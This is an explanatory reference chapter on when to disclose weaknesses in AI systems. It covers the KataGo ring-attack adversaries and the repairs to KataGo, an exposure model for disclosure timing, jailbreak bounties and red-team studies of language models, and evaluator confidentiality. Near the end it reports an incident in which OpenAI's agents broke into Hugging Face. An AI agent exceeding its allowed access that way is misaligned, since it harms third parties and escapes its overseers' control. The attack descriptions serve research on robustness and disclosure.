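DeepMind tried a different form of secrecy at the end of 2016. An unknown player called Master appeared on two Go websites and began beating the world's best professionals. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that it played more than 50 quick games without losing, although one counted as a tie after an opponent's internet connection failed. One professional who had lost to Master offered 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) to any human who could beat it. On 4 January 2017, Hassabis revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

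This time DeepMind concealed who was playing but let everyone see the moves. Many opponents suspected they were playing a program, but they could not be sure which one, and preparing would have been hard. Afterwards anyone could study the games. AlphaGo had played only about a dozen public games before, so the anonymous trial increased the public record several times over.

AlphaGo had now beaten many leading players, so one of Schaeffer and Plaat's objections to Deep Blue, that it had beaten only one, no longer applied. But the games were fast, which favours a computer according to Rémi Coulom, a developer of Go programs, and nobody had been able to look for this version's weaknesses before playing it. The 50 wins are good evidence of strength against unprepared professionals, but later attacks on KataGo showed that a Go program can be stronger than any human and still lose to someone who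 knows its weakness.

### Contests that gave opponents more room to search

The poker program Libratus faced a more organised search for weaknesses. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and tested unusual bets for one another.

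The professionals had good reason to try unusual bets. Libratus had worked out its early play for a limited number of bet sizes, and treated any other bet as if it were one of these. A player who found a size that this approximated poorly could make money from it. But each night the program calculated better responses to the sizes they had been using, so a weakness they found one day could be gone the next. Libratus finished about $1.77 million ahead in chips.

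That result is much stronger evidence than a six-game match because it rests on far more play and the opponents could pool what they learned. But Libratus received repairs every night, and without them it might have done worse against 20 days of shared discoveries.

OpenAI let far more people look for weaknesses in its program for one-on-one games of Dota 2, a video game in which players fight for control of a map. In August 2017 the program beat top professionals. OpenAI then let visitors at the game's main tournament play it, and some soon won with odd tactics, such as luring away the computer-controlled troops that normally fight alongside each player. Their wins exposed a weakness that had not shown up against the professionals, who had played well but in ordinary ways.

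In April 2019 a later system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in the five-a-side game by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games and lost the other 42, to 29 different teams. Some teams therefore beat it more than once, which suggests they had found a method they could repeat.

Few of those losses would have appeared in a short match. The table gives the chance that a weakness appears at least once if nobody is looking for it and it makes the program lose one game in 20, or one in 100.

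| Number of games | Weakness costs 1 game in 20 | Weakness costs 1 game in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (AlphaGo against Lee) | 23% | 5% |
| 6 (each Deep Blue match) | 26% | 6% |
| 50 (roughly the Master games) | 92% | 39% |
| 7,257 (OpenAI Five in public play) | almost certain | almost certain |

An opponent who knows about a weakness can trigger it far more often. If a developer limits a demonstration to five or six games and doesn't disclose the faults it has found, a rare weakness is therefore unlikely to be exposed, even if the developer does nothing else to hide it.

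### Do human players not hide things too?

The natural defence of IBM and DeepMind is that players have always kept their preparation secret. Grandmasters save new opening moves for important games and do not publish lists of the positions they dislike. Kasparov did the same in 1997, and Schaeffer and Plaat describe him surprising experts in game four with an opening he had never used in a tournament. He also accepted the terms of the match, and said so in *Time*.

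Kasparov's opponents, however, already had his whole record. Schaeffer and Plaat mention that anyone could buy CDs containing hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games, and IBM had grandmasters to help choose Deep Blue's openings. Both sides hid their plans, but only Kasparov had to start without knowing how his opponent usually played, because he had no games by the version he was about to meet.

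This reply is weaker in AlphaGo's case. Go professionals had studied Lee's games for years, but AlphaGo learned first from about 100,000 games by strong amateurs and then from playing itself. There is little evidence that it was prepared specifically for Lee. Lee was at a disadvantage because he had no current record of AlphaGo's play, whether or not DeepMind used the record of his.

Programs can also change faster than people. A champion's old games remain a fair guide because a person who abandons a familiar style usually plays worse, as Kasparov did in 1997 and Lee did in his third game. A developer can replace its program with a much stronger one in a few months, and the old program's games then mislead anyone who relies on them.

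The defence is therefore reasonable as a rule for sport, provided both players understand the terms. It is less convincing when a company presents the result as proof that its machine has overtaken the best human players, because those players earn their rank against rivals who have studied them. By that standard, Kasparov's request for ten games was modest, since a human challenger for his title would have had hundreds of games on public record.

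## Does publishing a weakness help attackers more than defenders?

In a match, a published weakness is useful to almost no one but the opponent, but in other settings it also helps people who can repair the system or protect themselves from it. Computer security specialists have argued for decades about whether attackers or defenders gain more, and they usually start from a rule for nineteenth-century military codes.

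### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon meant

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for secure military communication. In the best known, which Hall and colleagues quote, he wrote that a system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to "The enemy knows the system being used," which is known as Shannon's maxim.

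Both men were advising designers. An army that takes the advice assumes that the enemy will eventually get hold of the machine, so it relies only on the secrecy of a key, a short piece of information that it can change quickly if the enemy captures a courier. It does not have to publish the machine's blueprints. Hall and colleagues say that the modern version of this advice doesn't oblige anyone to disclose every detail of a system either.

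Kerckhoffs's principle is less useful to an engineer who has just found a flaw. A fraud model that misses small payments already violates the principle, because its safety depends on thieves not knowing that it misses them. Kerckhoffs would presumably have told the company to build a better model, but that doesn't settle what the company should tell banks and the public in the meantime. If the weakness leaks, the company can't simply replace it as it could a leaked key.

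Hall and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack that exploits it, so hiding a known attack leaves the flaw for the next person to find. Publishing the attack also teaches other designers what to avoid. But Hall and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should publish everything immediately. Security researchers generally prefer coordinated disclosure, and they expect a paper about an attack to also offer a remedy or some wider insight.

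### Software, locks and nuclear weapons

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises the legal scholar Peter Swire's 2004 model of when disclosure helps security. Swire weighed the help disclosure gives attackers against the defensive work it stimulates. He thought publishing software code helps defenders more, because flaws in software are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of them improve the code. An army has no such reason to publish a map of its landmines, since it has little to learn from outsiders.

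Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel later asked when a government should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in commercial nuclear power plants. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Shapiro and Siegel found that the answer depends on how likely the terrorists are to know the information already, and on whether the government can use openness to get the weaknesses fixed.

Shevlane and Dafoe break these two conditions down. For attackers, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could understand and use it. For defenders, they ask whether defenders already knew, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. The attackers who gain most from publication are those skilled enough to use the knowledge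 but not to discover it. In the fraud case, an expert gang might find the small-payment gap on its own, and a petty thief with one stolen card could do little with it, so a warning would mostly help the gangs in between.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defense that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, because everyone in a field can make that argument at the same time. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

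Their comparison of three fields shows that whether disclosure helps defenders depends heavily on how well they can respond. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find software flaws on their own. Disclosing software flaws therefore tends to favour defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

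Publishing a flaw in mechanical locks often can't lead to a repair. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, and each building's owner would have had to replace the locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In his own field, publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair.

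Publishing designs for nuclear weapons technology favours attackers much more, because there is no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb. In the 1960s, publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium would have made hostile neighbours more able to destroy each other's cities and done almost nothing to help them protect their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing is less favourable to security in AI than in software. However, they mainly discuss research that people could misuse, such as speech synthesis that lets a criminal imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which no developer can patch. When the weakness is in the AI system itself, the developer can at least try to fix it. Whether publication then works as it does for software or as it did for locks depends largely on how long the fix takes.

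### A model of exposure

This reference uses its own, deliberately simple model. A developer has found a weakness and needs T years to fix it. Attackers do not know of it yet, but they may rediscover it, which means independently finding a weakness that its first finder kept secret. They do so at a constant rate of r per year, so the chance of discovery is the same each week until it happens. The exposure is the length of time during which attackers know of the weakness and no fix exists, and harm accrues at a steady pace throughout it.

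If the developer publishes at once, attackers know from the first day, and the exposure lasts until the fix. If the developer says nothing, the exposure begins only when an attacker finds the weakness. The probability that this has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this probability over the whole T years gives

expected exposure under secrecy = T − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

| Time needed for a fix | r = 0.1 a year | r = 1 a year | r = 5 a year |
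|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 day | 11 days | 39 days |
| 1 year | 18 days | 134 days | 292 days |
| 3 years | 149 days | 748 days | 1,022 days |

Publication reduces the exposure only if it leads to a fix in fewer days than the table shows. For example, a developer might need a year to fix a weakness in private. If attackers rediscover such weaknesses at a rate of 0.1 a year, the fix must come within 18 days of publication for publishing to be worthwhile. At a rate of 5 a year, the limit is 292 days.

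Now suppose the developer would take a year to fix the weakness without public pressure, but only three months if customers and newspapers were asking about it. Publication then leads to about 91 days of exposure. Secrecy leads to 134 days when r is 1, which is worse, but only 18 days when r is 0.1, which is much better. Public pressure is a common argument for disclosure, but it is a good one only when attackers would probably have found the weakness soon anyway.

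Slow repairs greatly increase exposure even when the weakness is kept secret. When r is low, exposure grows roughly with the square of the repair time, so a fix that takes three years instead of one raises exposure from 18 days to 149.

The model's largest omission is the people who could rely on the system less, or stop relying on it, if they knew about the weakness. Banks, for example, could cap small payments. The model also assumes that attackers do equal harm however they learned of the weakness. But a gang that finds it on its own may tell nobody, whereas publication reaches every gang at once. If the single gang did only a fifth of the damage, the 134 days in the table would count as about 27, and publication would have to bring a fix within that time.

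The model also leaves out other factors that favour publication. One is that rival developers may have products that share the weakness. Attacks may also go unnoticed for longer when nobody outside the company knows what to look for. The developer may not be working on a fix, in which case silence only prolongs T.

### How often do others find the same weakness?

The best-known estimates of r come from software, and they differ by a factor of about three. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organisation, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws unknown to the maker. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 6% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. That same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate discoveries among some 4,300 flaws, many of them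 in web browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15 to 20% were found by two or more people within a year.

In the model, these shares correspond to rates of about 0.06 and 0.16 to 0.22 a year. If a fix takes a year, the expected exposure under secrecy is about 11 days using the RAND figure and 28 to 38 days using the other. Both are short enough that keeping the weakness secret while the maker prepares a patch seems sensible.

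Neither study could count flaws that attackers found and kept secret, so the true rates may be higher. The samples also differ. A group that collects exploits for use has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice, while many researchers search popular browsers for bugs. Both studies also predate AI systems that can search large bodies of code for flaws. If such systems made rediscovery ten times as fast, the RAND rate would rise to 0.6 a year and the 11 days to about 90.

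For weaknesses in AI systems themselves, r depends even more on who is looking. AISI's experts found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in six hours, but casual users might never have come across it, so a constant yearly rate describes such a weakness poorly.

Partial disclosure can raise r too. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it at first withheld the larger versions for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their version. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed one of them, write that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious person could do the same. The students rebuilt a capability rather than uncovering a weakness, but a fraud company that announced "small payments" and withheld the amounts would run a similar risk.

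### The ring that KataGo could not see

Go provides unusually good evidence on r and T. KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing itself. Players all over the world practise against it and use it to analyse games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose it as the target for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

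The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. These versions were available because KataGo's entire training history is public.

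The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It lured KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rule for computer games. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a data-centre chip used for AI. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games, so T was close to zero for this weakness.

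The team then repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a weakness that was much harder to remove. The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save its stones at many points but does not. In most of these games, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring, and often until the move before.

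KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines about 4,000 positions before each move, but the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games at that setting. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took 2,223 chip-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that ordinary amateurs beat it.

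Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that had no connection to the team. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Jean-loup Gailly had to play many games against HandTalk to find its weaknesses, but anyone can now learn the ring attack by reading about it.

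In a conference talk about the attack, Wang and colleagues suggested that Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo might have gone very differently if he had known about this weakness. That is possible, but nobody has tested the 2016 version of AlphaGo for the weakness, and that version learned partly from human games.

KataGo's history suggests different values of r for ordinary play and deliberate search. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either weakness, although many people had been playing against the program for about three years. If players had been rediscovering the ring at a rate of 1 a year, it would have had only a 5% chance of going unnoticed for that long, so ordinary play probably uncovers such a weakness less than once a year. A deliberate search is much faster, since 100 chips would complete the 2,223 chip-days of computation in about three weeks.

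The team also published its code, so anyone can run the same search on another program. This raises r for weaknesses that no one has found yet, and a developer can't prevent that by keeping one flaw secret.

### Three ways of repairing KataGo

In mid-December 2022, Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. As online players discovered other versions of the ring, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Swire's argument for openness predicts this kind of help from outsiders.

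The training worked against the original attack. By May 2023, the adversary could not win any of 50 games against the newest KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then extended their adversary's training by about half, this time against the repaired program. The adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, still using a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed the contest for another year in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's December 2023 network had received over twice as much of the special training, but a further-trained adversary beat it in 65% of games. A different adversary found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for no reason. In February 2024 Wu added examples of both attacks to the training. Another adversary, which makes bigger rings, still won 56% of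 games against the May 2024 network, with KataGo examining more than 65,000 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds so that each new defender practised against the latest attacker. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it even when the defender examined 65,000 positions. They then trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the defender's total computing. This attacker won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions but only 4% when it examined about 4,000, so the nine rounds gave some protection.

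Wu had suggested that the ring problem might come from KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that the program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games, again with a ring. They now suspect that the cause is either learning by self-play or deep learning in general.

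Ju et al. report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that a later design, which mixes the two types of network, reduced an adversary program's chance of success from about 70% to 24%. This is a considerable improvement, but the earlier defences also looked good until somebody trained a new attacker against them.

For the original ring attack, T was about five months, from December 2022 to May 2023. For ring attacks in general, it was at least 17 months, since they still worked on the May 2024 network. A developer that announces a fix may mean that the original attack no longer works, while a user will usually care whether any ring attack still does.

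With a repair time of 17 months and a rediscovery rate of one a year, the model gives an expected exposure under secrecy of about 240 days. Publishing the ring attack did not lead to a complete fix within that time, so by the model's measure, publication was worse than secrecy. However, a lost game of Go does so little harm that hardly anybody would have wanted the researchers to keep the attack secret.

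In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a defender needs little computing to resist any one fixed attack, but a lot to resist an attacker who keeps adapting. Publishing an attack therefore saves the defender the search, which takes most of the computing. It also saves attackers the search, and they can use the attack immediately, while the defender still has to train against it. Once the defender has done so, attackers can adapt the attack.

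Publishing a weakness also warns other developers. Players have used rings to beat FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. Keeping the code secret gave little protection, because researchers found the weakness in a similar open-source program. For a closed system, r therefore includes discoveries that people make in similar open systems.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that defenders might do better with programs that keep changing while an attacker studies them. Libratus did something like this in its poker match by repairing itself overnight. Wang and colleagues add that each win against the retrained KataGo took more computing than before, so with enough further training, attacks might require too much computing to find. If either approach works, publication will become safer.

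### Safeguards that improve and then slip back

The evidence from language models is more hopeful but less settled. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training in which automated attackers and the model they attack improve together. The models became steadily more robust, including on tests outside the training. However, some attackers settled into a narrow range of approaches, and if attackers in training are less varied than real ones, the model will be less prepared for real attacks than its scores suggest.

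Robustness does not always carry over from one release to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested successive Claude models and found that the overall success rate of attacks fell by about half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The rate then roughly tripled with the next small update, Fable 5.1, and ended up higher than it was for Opus 4.8. Part of the rise occurred because Fable 5.1 refused fewer of the test questions, but the study attributes the rest to a real loss of robustness.

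The exposure model assumes that a fix is permanent. If a later update undoes the fix, attackers who have read about the weakness may be able to exploit it again. This risk counts against publishing full details even after a repair. But it also gives users a reason to want each new version retested for old faults, and outsiders can do that only if someone has told them what the faults were.

### Two conclusions from the same difficulty

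In July 2022, specialists in AI, security and law met at a workshop to discuss whether the usual methods for handling software flaws would work for AI. The workshop report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), gives several reasons why AI weaknesses are hard to patch. A weakness usually arises from the interaction of the training data with the training method, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining the model can be expensive, can make it worse at its ordinary work, and rarely comes with a guarantee against new weaknesses. If customers have adapted the model, a fix for one copy may not work on another.

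It can also be unclear what needs fixing. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera may be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun.

The participants drew opposite conclusions from these difficulties. One suggested that developers should keep more secrets, because disclosing a weakness that has no patch makes exploitation more likely. Another argued that the lack of a patch makes disclosure more urgent. The main justification for the period of silence in coordinated disclosure is that it encourages the developer to produce a patch. If no patch is coming, silence only stops users from protecting themselves. The workshop reached no consensus on whether to change the procedure, and many participants opposed publicly disclosing the existence of every vulnerability.

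The exposure model can also include users' responses. Suppose no fix will arrive during the period, but users who hear of the weakness can avoid some share of the harm, for example by capping small payments. Publication exposes them to the remaining harm from the first day, while secrecy exposes them to all of it, but only after rediscovery. Publication does less harm if the share they can avoid is greater than (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT), where T is now the length of the period.

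| Period without a fix | r = 0.1 a year | r = 1 a year | r = 5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 63% | 20% |
| 5 years | 79% | 20% | 4% |

The participant who wanted more secrecy is right about weaknesses that attackers are unlikely to find and that users can do little about. If r is 0.1 a year, a warning is worthwhile over one year only if it lets users avoid 95% of the harm. The other participant is right about weaknesses that attackers will find soon, or that will remain for years. If r is 1 a year, a warning is worthwhile over five years if it lets users avoid just over a fifth of the harm.

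Keeping a permanent weakness secret also delays attackers for only a limited time. The average delay before they learn of it is at most 1 ÷ r years, which is ten years at a rate of 0.1 and 73 days at a rate of 5. If a developer never expects to fix a weakness that attackers will find within months, it has to plan for attackers knowing about it.

In the fraud company's case, suppose that a cap on small payments would prevent 70% of the thefts and that thieves would find the gap at a rate of 1 a year. If the engineers cannot close the gap within the year, the company should warn the banks, because 70% is more than the 63% in the table. The case for warning them is stronger if the company can do so without telling the thieves.

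These calculations assume that the developer is willing to look for weaknesses. Several workshop participants thought that AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than ordinary software flaws, which gives companies a strong incentive not to disclose them. Musser and colleagues add that some organisations may prefer not to find out about their own vulnerabilities. A duty to publish could make this worse if a company could avoid it by not testing.

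### When a warning does harm

Learning of a weakness does not always make users safer. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, imagine researchers who find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can patch it. The scenario stipulates that no attacker will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public. But some patients who heard about it might have the implant removed out of fear and lose a treatment they need.

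Disclosure can only have harmful consequences in this case. But the patients have the device inside their bodies, and there is a strong argument that they have a right to know about the weakness and decide for themselves. Kohno and colleagues find good arguments for both choices and do not pick one. They designed the case so that weighing benefits against harms would conflict with respecting people's rights, and the exposure model covers only the benefits and harms.

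In real cases, a developer can rarely be certain that no attacker will appear. It also has a commercial interest in believing that its customers would overreact, so it can easily persuade itself that news of a flaw would only frighten them. The imaginary researchers have nothing to sell, so their worry about the patients is easier to believe than the same worry from the manufacturer.

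## What do confidentiality agreements stop testers and researchers from saying?

A developer's staff, contractors and customers may all see its system fail, and some will want to tell other people. Contracts largely determine what each of them may say, and they usually sign these before anyone knows what the tests will find.

### What an agreement contains

Suppose the fraud-detection company hires an outside tester before releasing its model. The agreement would normally begin by defining confidential information, often as anything not yet public that the company shows the tester. The definition may also cover whatever the tester produces with the company's model. Under this wider definition, the fact that the model misses small payments is confidential even if the tester discovered it and the company didn't know.

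Most agreements exempt information that is already public, that the tester already had, that somebody else lawfully supplied, or that the tester worked out without using confidential material. Most also let the tester obey a court order, and whistleblower laws can override the contract in some cases. The exemption for independent work can be hard to use. After the release, the tester could open an ordinary account and try small payments again, but if they first saw the pattern in the company's private logs, they would struggle to prove that the later test didn't rely on those logs.

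Confidentiality agreements often require silence for two to five years, and longer for trade secrets, regardless of how long the weakness lasts. If the engineers close the small-payment gap in three months and the agreement runs for three years, the tester must stay silent for another 33 months, even though thieves would then gain little from the news and scientists could still learn from it.

Agreements differ most in their rules on publication. Some let the developer only comment on a draft, while others let it demand that passages be removed or block the report entirely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Such a term gives the company a veto over the report if the contract's definition of "confidential" includes test results.

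An agreement can bar those who sign it from revealing that it exists or who funded the work. Epoch AI, which makes the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, could not at first reveal that OpenAI had paid for it. When such facts are secret, readers have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### Staff who leave

Employees usually know more about a system's faults than any outside tester. OpenAI's terms for departing employees caused a public dispute in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described them in *Vox*. The company asked people who left to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign. He said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

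Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

Their ordinary duty of confidentiality remained. Unlike that duty, a promise not to criticise also covers facts that are already public. A former engineer at the fraud company who had made such a promise could not safely repeat a newspaper's report about the small payments. Once released from the promise, the engineer could discuss the report but still could not reveal the company's logs.

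In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public where no adequate process existed, but accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

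OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy that October. Anthropic later published its own, which seems to let outside evaluators use the reporting channel too, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. Reports go to a senior Anthropic executive, so an evaluator worried about a redacted finding would be reporting it to the company that redacted it.

### Customers and the DeWitt clause

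Customers rarely negotiate a confidentiality agreement, but the terms they accept when they buy a product can restrict what they publish about it. The best-known example is the DeWitt clause, a licence term that forbids customers to disclose benchmark results without the vendor's consent. In 1983 David DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, reportedly asked the university to dismiss DeWitt. Oracle then added the clause to its licence, and other vendors copied it.

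The clause has affected published research. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis* (2009), Andrew Pavlo, DeWitt and colleagues tested a commercial database that they called only "DBMS-X", presumably because of such a clause. Readers could learn how that kind of database performed, but a company choosing a product could not tell which one to avoid.

In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using a similar clause that also covered reviews. The court objected that the wording misled customers by suggesting the restriction came from a law or regulation. The ruling therefore did not establish a general right to publish test results.

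Some vendors have since replaced the ban with conditions. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, which both sell access to AI models, have allowed customers to publish benchmark results if they include everything needed to repeat the test and accept tests of their own products in return. These conditions suit comparisons of speed, but repeating a test of a weakness requires the trigger, which is the part that helps attackers most. A bank that wanted to warn others about small payments without revealing the exact amounts would have difficulty meeting the first condition.

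The terms of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. This could make a rival hesitate to compare those models with its own, although developers seem to accept testing in practice. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in late July 2025 for breaking its terms, it told *Wired* that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard industry practice.

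### Bounties and researchers without a contract

Some bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, require participants to keep what they find confidential. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for its ChatGPT agent, a single prompt that would make it answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers. Participants, who applied or were invited, signed a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI.

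There is a good reason to keep a working prompt of this kind secret, since a warning would do little to help potential victims of a biological weapon protect themselves. Silence about whether anyone succeeded is harder to justify. Under OpenAI's terms, the public learns this only if the company announces it. Anthropic took a less restrictive approach in February 2025. After inviting the public to attack a demonstration of its safeguards, it reported that four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

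Many AI companies have no bounty or other way to report a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched company websites and bounty platforms for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They found policies for 168 of them, some no more than a contact address with a few lines of text. The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no reporting channel.

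Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers sorted 422 passages of the relevant text by theme, and two of them classified the same 100 passages separately to check that they agreed. Among the policies, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection (slipping instructions into material that the model reads). Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, and 17% accepted reports of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

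Across the whole sample, Piao and colleagues counted 46 companies that explained which AI reports they wanted, 115 that did not mention such reports, and 103 that rejected them or had no reporting channel. They also examined 320 public incidents involving companies in the sample. Most of these incidents were about harmful or false content, which the policies tended to exclude.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that a bounty excludes will get no payment and may get no protection from a lawsuit. But that researcher may not have promised to keep quiet. The study measured what companies were willing to receive, so it doesn't show how often they prevented someone from publishing.

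Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), addressed the risks to researchers who have no contract with a developer. They proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow a disclosure policy. They also wanted researchers protected from account suspension, because a company can end a research project without going to court by closing the researcher's account. To separate researchers from attackers, a developer could let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts it suspends.

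*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, also proposed the standard flaw report described earlier, disclosure programmes that cover more than security faults, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected developer. These protections would help someone who discovers the small-payment gap through an ordinary account, but they would not release a contractor from an agreement already signed.

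### Evaluators with early access

METR, a US non-profit, and Apollo Research test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often before release. Both depend on developers for access, and developers' control over their reports has varied. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. It said this was not true of the other reports on its website.

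METR has often reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports and could see what the public versions left out. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and found the redactions "justified on balance". METR (2026) also had the full version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope. Readers cannot check the missing passages themselves, but they at least know that an outsider has read them.

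METR has also published an unfavourable verdict under such an arrangement. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR drew on non-public material from Anthropic for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

Government testers also work under agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that findings from tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped Anthropic improve its defences against misuse. Participants in a discussion recorded by UK AISI saw a tension between being open about methods and keeping dangerous capabilities hard to reproduce, and they did not settle what to share. *What information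 should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators aim to be as transparent as possible and, where feasible, give enough detail for others to repeat their work.

A developer can put pressure on a report without a formal veto. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters, OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the evaluators' report. The evaluators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and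 redacted the report.

The same two organisations accepted tighter terms for a review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, carried out between 21 July and 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

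### Is restricted access better than none?

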